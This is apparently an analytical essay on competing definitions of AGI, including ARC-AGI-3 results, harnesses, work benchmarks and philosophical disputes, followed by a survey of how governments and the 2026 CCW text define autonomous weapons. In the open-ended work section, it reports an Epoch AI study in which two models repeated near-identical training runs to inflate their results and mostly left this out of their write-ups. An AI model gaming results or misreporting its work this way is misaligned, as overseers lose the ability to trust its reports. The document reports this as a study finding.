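The third version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment to work out what counts as winning, then get through increasingly difficult levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they wait for the player to move, so quick reflexes don't help.

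The formula scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the player's number and squaring the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops one lucky shortcut from inflating the total.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a pass mark of 100% would fail most people.

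In March 2026, no frontier model scored even 1%. Eight months later, one scored 100%.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

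The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79%. ARC Prize's table doesn't name the harness used for the 97.7% score, but a score that far above the standard result presumably comes from an adapted harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted harness, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than models for longer. It found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person.

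However, a score based on actions leaves out the money spent on running the model. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The score also doesn't adjust for a model's extensive training before its first move, although Chollet's definition is supposed to account for that kind of experience.

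ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite endings, and the foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is working on a fourth version, which Faisal reports will test invention. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between people and machines, so its threshold changes as models improve. That suits researchers, but a law naming one version could be out of date within a year.

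### The effect of the harness

A harness is the software, tools and instructions placed around a model when people test or use it. Among other things, it controls what information carries over from one request to the next, which matters a lot in a game that the player has to figure out over hundreds of moves.

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on simple puzzle games when it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out afresh each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

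OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarizes older material instead of deleting it. With no change to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the amount of text it produced fell to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but both settings were already in use in its ordinary products. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

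A harness built for the benchmark can contain much of the solution. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a third. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Such scores partly or wholly measure the ingenuity of the people who prepared the harness.

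ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with. The adapted harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the standard harness mostly tests how well a model takes notes. The model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the adapted harness.

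The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. But the lower score doesn't show the model's "real" ability either, because any model needs software to pass its moves to the games, and that software has to either keep or discard the model's reasoning.

The harness can matter more than the model in determining whether a system passes. With a pass mark of 75% and the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 would pass and GPT-6.2 Astra would fail. With a pass mark of 99% and adapted harnesses, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass and Claude Fable 5.2 would fail. A company would have a reason to submit its model with a poor harness if it wanted to avoid the legal duties attached to AGI, or with a good one if it wanted publicity. A model that failed could also reach the pass mark later if a customer wrote a better harness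 for it. A regulator worried about what people can do with a model should therefore test it with the best harness available and repeat the test as harnesses improve. A common minimal harness is better for comparing models, but it can badly understate what they can do in use.

GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness is the clearest example of a system that seems general but fails a test of learning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the opposite case, an agent that seems narrow but does well on such a test. Frieder built it for the foundation's annual contest. It runs a cut-down open-source model on a single graphics card, without internet access, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though the figures aren't strictly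 comparable because the contest used a different set of games. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, and most of that work went into doing well at two kinds of puzzle on limited hardware.

### Work

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition has been unusually influential, including in contracts. Its advantage is that it concerns something people care about, since a model that does well on puzzles but can't do a job would not qualify.

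The charter's definition is much less precise than it sounds. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages. In an economy with 60 clerks who earn $50,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $150,000 each, an AI system that outperformed all the clerks and none of the surgeons would cover 60% of the jobs but only a third of the wages. The value of work also changes, because its price tends to fall once software can do it cheaply. A system could therefore master one occupation after another while most of the remaining economic value moved to work it couldn't do. The charter also requires systems to be highly autonomous, so a model that outperformed every professional but only worked under close supervision might not count as AGI. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by rating autonomy on a separate scale.

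Two benchmarks built from real jobs come closest to testing the definition. One, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 44 occupations. Professionals in each field compare a model's work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, with an experienced person's, without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the human expert in just under half the comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

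The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety, gives AI systems whole freelance projects, such as drawing up architectural plans, making a video or rendering a product in 3D. The work has to be good enough for a client to accept. Christopher S. Penn's *What the 2.5% Success Rate on the Remote Labor Index Means* (2026) reported a success rate of 2.5% in January.

Models of about the same generation were therefore either well on the way to the charter's standard or far from it, depending on the benchmark. GDPval tasks are limited in scope and come with clear instructions. A freelance project has many steps and files, and one serious mistake can lead a client to reject the whole project. Neither benchmark covers nursing, construction or other physical work, which the charter's definition does not exclude.

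These figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The 2.5% predates the whole rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model state-of-the-art at professional work, but EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for it. It is therefore unclear whether the model meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and a high score on puzzle games cannot settle that.

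A large enough collection of narrow programs could satisfy the charter without seeming general. One program might process insurance claims, another drive lorries and a third read X-rays, with thousands more for other occupations. None could do another's job, but together they might qualify because the charter refers to "systems" in the plural. GPT-5, by contrast, seems general but does not satisfy the charter. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and it could talk sensibly about almost any occupation, but it belongs to the generation of models that failed at nearly all of the freelance projects.

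## Whether present systems already qualify

Whether the models of late 2026 qualify as AGI depends on which of the tests described so far is used. Models have passed Turing's test and mastered ARC Prize's games, but nobody has shown that any of them outperforms people at most economically valuable work or scores 100% on the abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Some researchers think that AGI has arrived anyway, and that critics can deny it only by holding machines to a higher standard than people.

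### The case that AGI is here

The clearest statement of this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in the journal *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it is competent in many domains (breadth) and performs well within them (depth).
2. Today's frontier language models have both breadth and depth.
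3. Therefore, they are generally intelligent.

According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California San Diego, Chen and colleagues' definition does not require perfection, mastery of every cognitive task, a human-like mind or superintelligence. No person is perfect or can do everything, and nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. A body isn't necessary either. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, which did not make him less intelligent.

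Chen and colleagues base their claim about current models on accumulated evidence rather than a single test, because that is how people judge one another. They sort this evidence into three tiers: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and superhuman performance, meaning revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In early 2026, they judged that frontier models had reached the first two tiers, and they saw no reason to require the third, which few people reach.

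Results in mathematics have since strengthened the evidence of depth. In October 2026, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science, with a machine-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler versions within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimization, as Sophie Huiberts called them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI came the same month.

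Before these results, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, had dismissed AI proofs of some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They thought the proofs mainly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. Obscurity cannot explain the results of late 2026, because those problems were famous. Recombination is harder to rule out, but much of human mathematics also recombines known techniques, and nobody concludes from this that mathematicians lack intelligence.

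The case for breadth rests on the many things people do with frontier models other than proofs, such as programming, translation and legal research. The proofs are not evidence of breadth, because a narrow system can also outperform everyone at one task, as AlphaFold does at predicting the structure of proteins.

### Disputes over the definition

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining it. They consider benchmark results weak evidence of such competence because developers can train models for the tests. The history only partly supports their accusation. Gubrud's original definition, which was partly about replacing people at work, set a higher bar than Chen and colleagues do, but both definitions concern what a machine can do.

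Daniel Story raised a different problem in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They later reject the demand for a body as biased towards humans, although their own definition compares systems with humans. They could fix this by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did, but somebody would still have to decide what else "almost all" leaves out.

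The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to treating behaviour as sufficient evidence of intelligence. A program could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's argument only requires it to be possible in principle. He concludes that how a system works and how people built it should count as evidence alongside its answers. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. Maudlin answers that we already know other people have human brains, so the same behaviour is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a computer.

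The dispute over whether machines really think matters to a regulator mainly because a system's inner workings affect what it will do in untested situations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models kept giving confident ratings. A test that recorded only the final ratings would not have shown this difference.

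### Memory and learning

People who start a new job remember the first week when they begin the second, and many keep improving for years. A language model's training normally ends before its release, and the model doesn't learn from its daily work in a lasting way. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Models also need far more data than people do. Elisa Freschi, another Daily Nous commenter, contrasts the limited experience from which an infant learns a language with the billions of pieces of data used to train a model.

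Chen and colleagues reply that slow learning does not imply less ability, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. But their equal skill at chess doesn't show which of them would master the next game faster. Under Chollet's definition, which treats intelligence as efficiency in learning, the faster learner may well be more intelligent. The example therefore persuades only people who already think intelligence is a matter of what one can do now.

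David Duffy, a commenter, compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who may not remember earlier conversations. He doesn't think such a condition stops someone from being generally intelligent. Software can also supply some of the missing memory, as OpenAI showed with its changes to the ARC-AGI-3 harness.

The comparison with amnesia is a good argument for calling a model with poor long-term memory intelligent, but it is less useful for predicting how well the model can do a job. A brilliant person with severe amnesia might solve a hard problem in an afternoon, but few employers would put that person in charge of a year-long project. Poor long-term memory is therefore a weak reason to deny that a model meets the definition by Chen and colleagues, but a strong reason to deny that it meets the work-based definition in OpenAI's charter.

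### Uneven abilities

Chen and colleagues infer breadth from a sample of tasks, reasoning that a model that does well at mathematics, law and poetry is probably competent at much else. This inference is riskier for models than for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. A model that can prove a famous conjecture may still fail one of Kelly and colleagues' elementary problems by miscounting mugs.

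Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories, biases and illusions, and often state them with confidence. Human abilities are uneven too, so an excellent surgeon may be unable to draw. But people usually have some idea of their own weaknesses. One Daily Nous commenter suggests that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers might be incomplete, and would tend to make her mistakes there. He considers a language model's mistakes completely unpredictable.

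The word "completely" is too strong, since testers do find patterns in models' errors. Still, errors that are hard to predict make it difficult to establish a system's breadth from a sample of tasks, even though occasional errors are no reason to deny that the system is intelligent.

### Open-ended work

A computer can check the results of mathematical proofs, computer programs and puzzle games, so these tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for success. Choosing a promising line of research is harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links AI's progress in coding and mathematics to this difference.

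Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the most impressive evidence for AGI comes from the tasks that best suit current training methods.

All three were also involved in a direct test of open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference. They rejected both submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

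The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented computers that kept crashing. Their research judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A different model with a different harness failed in nearly all the same ways.

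Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. But some of their complaints were about objective errors. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar experiment by the research group Epoch AI, which measured the results instead of having them reviewed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch compared their inventions with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell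 to 15% after Epoch accounted for this. Fable 5's method made no real difference.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's did not mention it. Newer models, which had probably come across the human method in training, still didn't fully match it. Owen and Bye infer that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

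This experiment complicates the distinction that Kapoor and colleagues draw. Epoch could score the result automatically, just as a computer can check a proof, but the models still failed. This may be because a model can discard a faulty proof after little computation but may need hours of processor time to find out that a training method doesn't work. Models also do poorly on tasks that have no automatic check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

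Defenders of the view that AGI is here can reply that these tasks are too hard. Most people could not write an acceptable paper for a leading conference or invent a training method, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. This reply is good for research but weaker for routine professional work. Epoch also graded models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch's employees are specialists, though, so a model could fall short of them and still do the work better than most adults.

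Another reply is that AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

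A model can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people used AI to make a training script run faster. By its estimate, people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. But the task was fixed, its result was easy to measure, and people worked on it throughout.

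The weakness at open-ended research may not last. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and developers have released newer models since the ones that failed to match the human training method without help.

### Whether there is a threshold at all

*Turing cycles* (2026) disputes some of the details of *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* but objects more to the question itself. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about what both "intelligence" and "generality" mean, so both disagreements carry over to a term that combines them. One could conclude that there is no fact about where AGI begins, and that asking whether it has arrived is a waste of time.

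Chen and colleagues concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but add that people can recognize clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. Many other useful words lack an exact threshold. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an "adult", for example, so legislators set a legal age.

But AGI is a harder case than adulthood. People who disagree about who is an adult can still agree about who is older, because age is a single quantity. Generality involves many abilities, so the ranking of two systems can depend on how one combines their scores. More precise measurements would not remove that dependence, and neither would replacing the single threshold with a series of levels, as Morris and colleagues did.

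Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* proposes that a name is useful only if it helps people see a system clearly. "AGI" does badly by this standard today because, whether or not the label is applied, it conveys nothing about how a model's skill at mathematics differs from its research judgement.

Some disagreements about AGI are about what models can do, and others are about what the term should require. For example, Chen and colleagues agree with their critics that models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but they disagree about whether this disqualifies the models. More testing can settle disputes about what models can do, at least in principle, but not disputes about what the term should require.

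| Question | What the dispute is about | Could more testing settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones? | Facts | Yes, but people have to grade much of the work, which is slow and expensive |
| Can notes and other software make up for poor long-term memory? | Facts | Yes, with tasks that last for weeks |
| How often do models fail at things most people find easy? | Facts | Yes, with many versions of each task |
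| Must an AGI keep learning after its training? | The bar | No |
| Should testers compare it with an average adult or a specialist? | The bar | No |
| Does it matter how a system arrives at its answers? | Mostly the bar | Only where it affects performance on new tasks |

Test results may still change where people set the bar. If models without lasting memory failed at almost every long task, for example, more people would probably want to require it. But someone still has to choose a bar, and the sensible choice depends on the purpose. A company that wants to replace its staff should care about something like Epoch's employee standard, which the best models have not met. A philosopher who wants to know whether humans are still the only general intelligence could reasonably use the definition by Chen and colleagues, which the same models probably satisfy.

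## Definitions of autonomous weapons by function and by intelligence

Governments face a similar choice of threshold when they define autonomous weapons. A function-based definition covers any weapon that can perform certain tasks, chiefly selecting and engaging targets, without a person. An intelligence-based definition also requires higher abilities, such as understanding a commander's intent or learning after deployment. The table gives the key terms of nine definitions, most of which appear in UNIDIR's primer or in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

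| Definition | Key terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense (2012, revised 2023) | "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | Function |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) | "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention" | Function |
| Switzerland (by 2017) | carries out "tasks governed by IHL in partial or full replacement of a human" | Function |
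| Netherlands (2017) | selects and engages targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Function, with an added condition |
| CCW expert group (2026) | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | Function |
| United Kingdom (2017, since replaced) | "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" | Intelligence |
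| France (2016) | "total absence of human supervision" and, most likely, "self-learning capabilities" | Mostly intelligence |
| China (2018) | five characteristics, including learning that exceeds human expectations | Partly intelligence |
| Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) | an "artificial agent" able to "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" | Intelligence |

### Selecting and engaging targets

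Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of autonomous weapons to the US Department of Defense's 2012 Directive 3000.09. The department revised the directive in January 2023, and scholars were still quoting that version in November 2026. The revision replaced "human operator" with "operator", but Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive defines an operator as a person.

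Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous even if a person can override it, as long as it can operate without further input. The Phalanx in its automatic mode therefore qualifies, even though a sailor is watching. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but it may track targets, rank them and time its own shot. UNIDIR explains that the test is who chooses the target, so new technology does not make the definition obsolete.

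The Red Cross has defined autonomous weapons in much the same way for years. An older version of its definition spelled out the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Selecting covered searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covered using force against, neutralizing, damaging or destroying it. Neither the American nor the Red Cross definition requires AI or implies that the weapons it covers are unlawful.

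The Swiss definition is broader still. UNIDIR objected that nearly every modern weapon relies on software for a task that people used to do. Even an unguided bomb might qualify if a program had helped planners choose it. The Dutch definition is much narrower because it excludes any weapon that people can stop after launch. UNIDIR thought this might leave only a few systems, such as swarms or submersibles without communications. Adding a working radio link could remove a weapon from the Dutch category, even if nobody ever used the link.

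All these definitions depend on the word "select", and Sari finds no authoritative account of what it means. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and the weapon finds one and attacks it. If selection includes choosing the kind of vehicle, the operator and the weapon selected the target together. If selection only means picking out the particular vehicle, the weapon selected it alone, but this reading ignores the operator's contribution. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, complained in Conn's *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that nobody really knew whether "select" in the American definition meant anything more than "detect".

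A government could describe a very broad category, such as "all armed vehicles in this valley", as a target that a person has selected. Its weapon would then nominally be semi-autonomous.

### The text agreed in Geneva

The CCW's members dealt with part of this problem on 4 September 2026, when their Group of Governmental Experts, which has worked on the subject since 2017, adopted a report by consensus. Nearly 130 countries were involved, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Paragraph 25 of the Group's report covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that has the capabilities listed in the table.

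Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair put some shared understandings on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, so the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The chair also distinguished between personnel selecting a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and personnel specifying only a category and leaving the system to determine which objects in it to engage. In the second case, the system stays within the definition. On that reading, a weapon assigned "all armed vehicles in this valley" would still be covered.

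The text is part of a set of elements for a possible future agreement and is not law. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25 is only descriptive and that the elements create no new obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states at the CCW's review conference in November agreed to further talks but left open whether any resulting measures would be binding. The text is still the closest thing to an international definition so far, and it sets no threshold of intelligence.

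In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the draft's characterization "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. Sari is less satisfied with the final wording. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he explains that an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it by referring to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it.

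The chair held that "operating together" means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because parts of a network can operate together much more loosely. One sensor may detect a possible target, an analytical program may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which combination is the weapon. The text is about capability, so a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data to one. States that have joined Additional Protocol I might then have to put the sensor through a weapons review.

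The same uncertainty applies to the model that proposes targets. According to SIPRI, an earlier draft would not cover AI software that only supports human decisions about targets. A person who approves each strike is clearly intervening. But if the model's list went straight to a weapon that attacked without further approval, the model and the weapon would be operating together.

States also argued about the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes some states' objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon. The chair's compromise at that stage was to define "lethal" as having the capacity to kill a person, so that using a weapon only to destroy equipment would not exclude it from the definition. Lundgren and Wood think the final text is too broad because a system that shoots down missiles can kill people if the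 debris lands on a town, even though its designers never meant it to attack anyone.

### Understanding, learning and agency

In 2017, the UK Ministry of Defence used a much more demanding definition in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft. An autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction". It had to use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action and bring about a desired state, without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity would be predictable, but individual actions might not be. The doctrine called a system "automated" if it only followed preset rules with predictable outcomes.

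In the same document, the ministry declared that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. This did not require it to give up any weapons, because no machine of the time could plausibly understand a commander's intent, and so every British weapon counted as automated. These included the Royal Navy's Phalanx guns, which count as autonomous in their automatic mode under the American directive. UNIDIR notes that the UK elsewhere treated such guns as an exception to its position that people always decide which targets to acquire.

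Lundgren and Wood conclude that the definition appears to have served a political aim. Other governments could learn almost nothing from the declaration about what British weapons could do. In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI urged the government to align its definition with those of other countries. The ministry replaced the doctrine in 2022 with a less strict version, which Lundgren and Wood still consider narrower than the usual definition. In the new document, the ministry limits its denial to "armed autonomous aircraft systems", which it says the UK does not have and does not intend to develop.

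The old British definition was also hard to apply in practice. UNIDIR could not see how anyone would test whether a weapon "understands" an order or appreciates why a commander gave it. An inspector can observe a machine selecting a target, at least in a trial, but has no agreed way to check whether it understands an order.

France's 2016 definition is harder to classify as functional or intelligence-based. It required a total absence of human supervision, with no communication or control link to the chain of command, which is a condition about the human role. But France also expected such a weapon to adapt to its environment and probably to learn, arguing that nobody could program it in advance for the variety of real combat. UNIDIR replied that learning after deployment is a design choice. Developers can train a system and then freeze it before use.

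China combined several conditions in a position paper for the expert group in April 2018. It listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload, and has the means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the device once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
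5. Evolution: it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

Of the five characteristics, only evolution concerns intelligence. The definition is most naturally read as requiring all five, in which case almost no weapon qualifies. The Phalanx does not, because its crew can switch it off. A weapon that killed regardless of target would already break the rule of distinction, and few commanders would want one that they could not stop and that might learn to do something unexpected. The Dutch government similarly said of its own definition that it saw no reason why a state would want a weapon intrinsically outside human control.

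China later used the list to describe only some autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have essentially these five characteristics, from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but remain under human control and can be suspended by people at any time. China is also a member of the CCW and did not block the 2026 text, which mentions neither learning nor whether people can stop the weapon.

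The ethicists Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed the most detailed scholarly definition of this kind in 2022. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also" be able to change its transition rules, which determine how it moves between states. Its users deploy it to exert kinetic force against a physical object or a human being, and it can identify, select or attack the target without another agent intervening. The definition applies whether people are in, on or out of the loop. A lethal autonomous weapon is one whose goal is to exert such force against people.

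### Lundgren and Wood's critique

Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood, the second of whom also co-wrote *Stop Saying "AI"*, call the function-based definitions the "standard" view and the intelligence-based ones the "demanding" view. They approach both as engineers would, asking what a definition is for. A geneticist and a hunter need different definitions of a yellow Labrador, and neither definition is wrong. For a basic definition of autonomous weapons, on which others can build, they set six requirements:

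- It is as accurate as possible.
- It is useful in practice.
- Scientists and other interested groups can both accept it.
- It does not prejudge later debates, for instance by making the weapons illegal by definition.
- It does not depend on whether such weapons exist yet.
- It does not tie the weapons to one use or kind of target, such as attacks on people.

The British definition of 2017 does badly on the fifth requirement, since it allowed the government to deny having any such weapons.

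The standard view comes closer to meeting the listed criteria, but Lundgren and Wood find it too broad for most purposes. It covers landmines, radar-hunting missiles and missile defences that have existed for decades. They argue that it also covers a chatbot that a military has tuned for propaganda and released on social media, because the chatbot selects users as targets and engages them by posting messages without further human input. They argue that a definition is of little use if it puts this chatbot in the same class as a missile-armed drone.

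The landmine is a better example than the chatbot. The US definition begins with "a weapon system", so it covers the chatbot only if propaganda software is a weapon. The Red Cross's older definition refers to attacking a target, which is hard to apply to a social media post. A mine is certainly a weapon, and it detonates without human intervention when someone steps on it. But a drafter can exclude mines without changing the definition, as the US directive does by listing mines and cyber capabilities among the things to which it does not apply.

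Two of their other objections concern the wording. Taken literally, the standard view could cover a trained attack dog or even a soldier, since both select and engage targets without an operator. It also refers to what a system "can" do, so a drone with a broken sensor might not count as an autonomous weapon until it is repaired. A court is unlikely to apply the standard view to dogs or soldiers, but the word "can" would leave a gap in a treaty, because a state could claim that the weapons in its warehouse did not currently work.

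Lundgren and Wood criticize the demanding view more harshly, using Taddeo and Blanchard's definition as their main example. They think the term "artificial agent" sets far too high a standard, because an agent in ethics and law is someone who can bear responsibility, which no present machine can. The term "kinetic force" excludes jamming and cyberattacks. Because the definition also refers to the purpose of a deployment, a missile-armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its owners sent it out only to take pictures, and would become one again if they ordered it to strike during the flight.

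Their most serious charge is that the definition is prejudicial. They argue that a weapon that rewrites its own programming in the field could not pass a proper weapons review, because reviewers could not foresee its effects. Anyone who accepts such a definition has therefore accepted, before any debate, that autonomous weapons are illegal.

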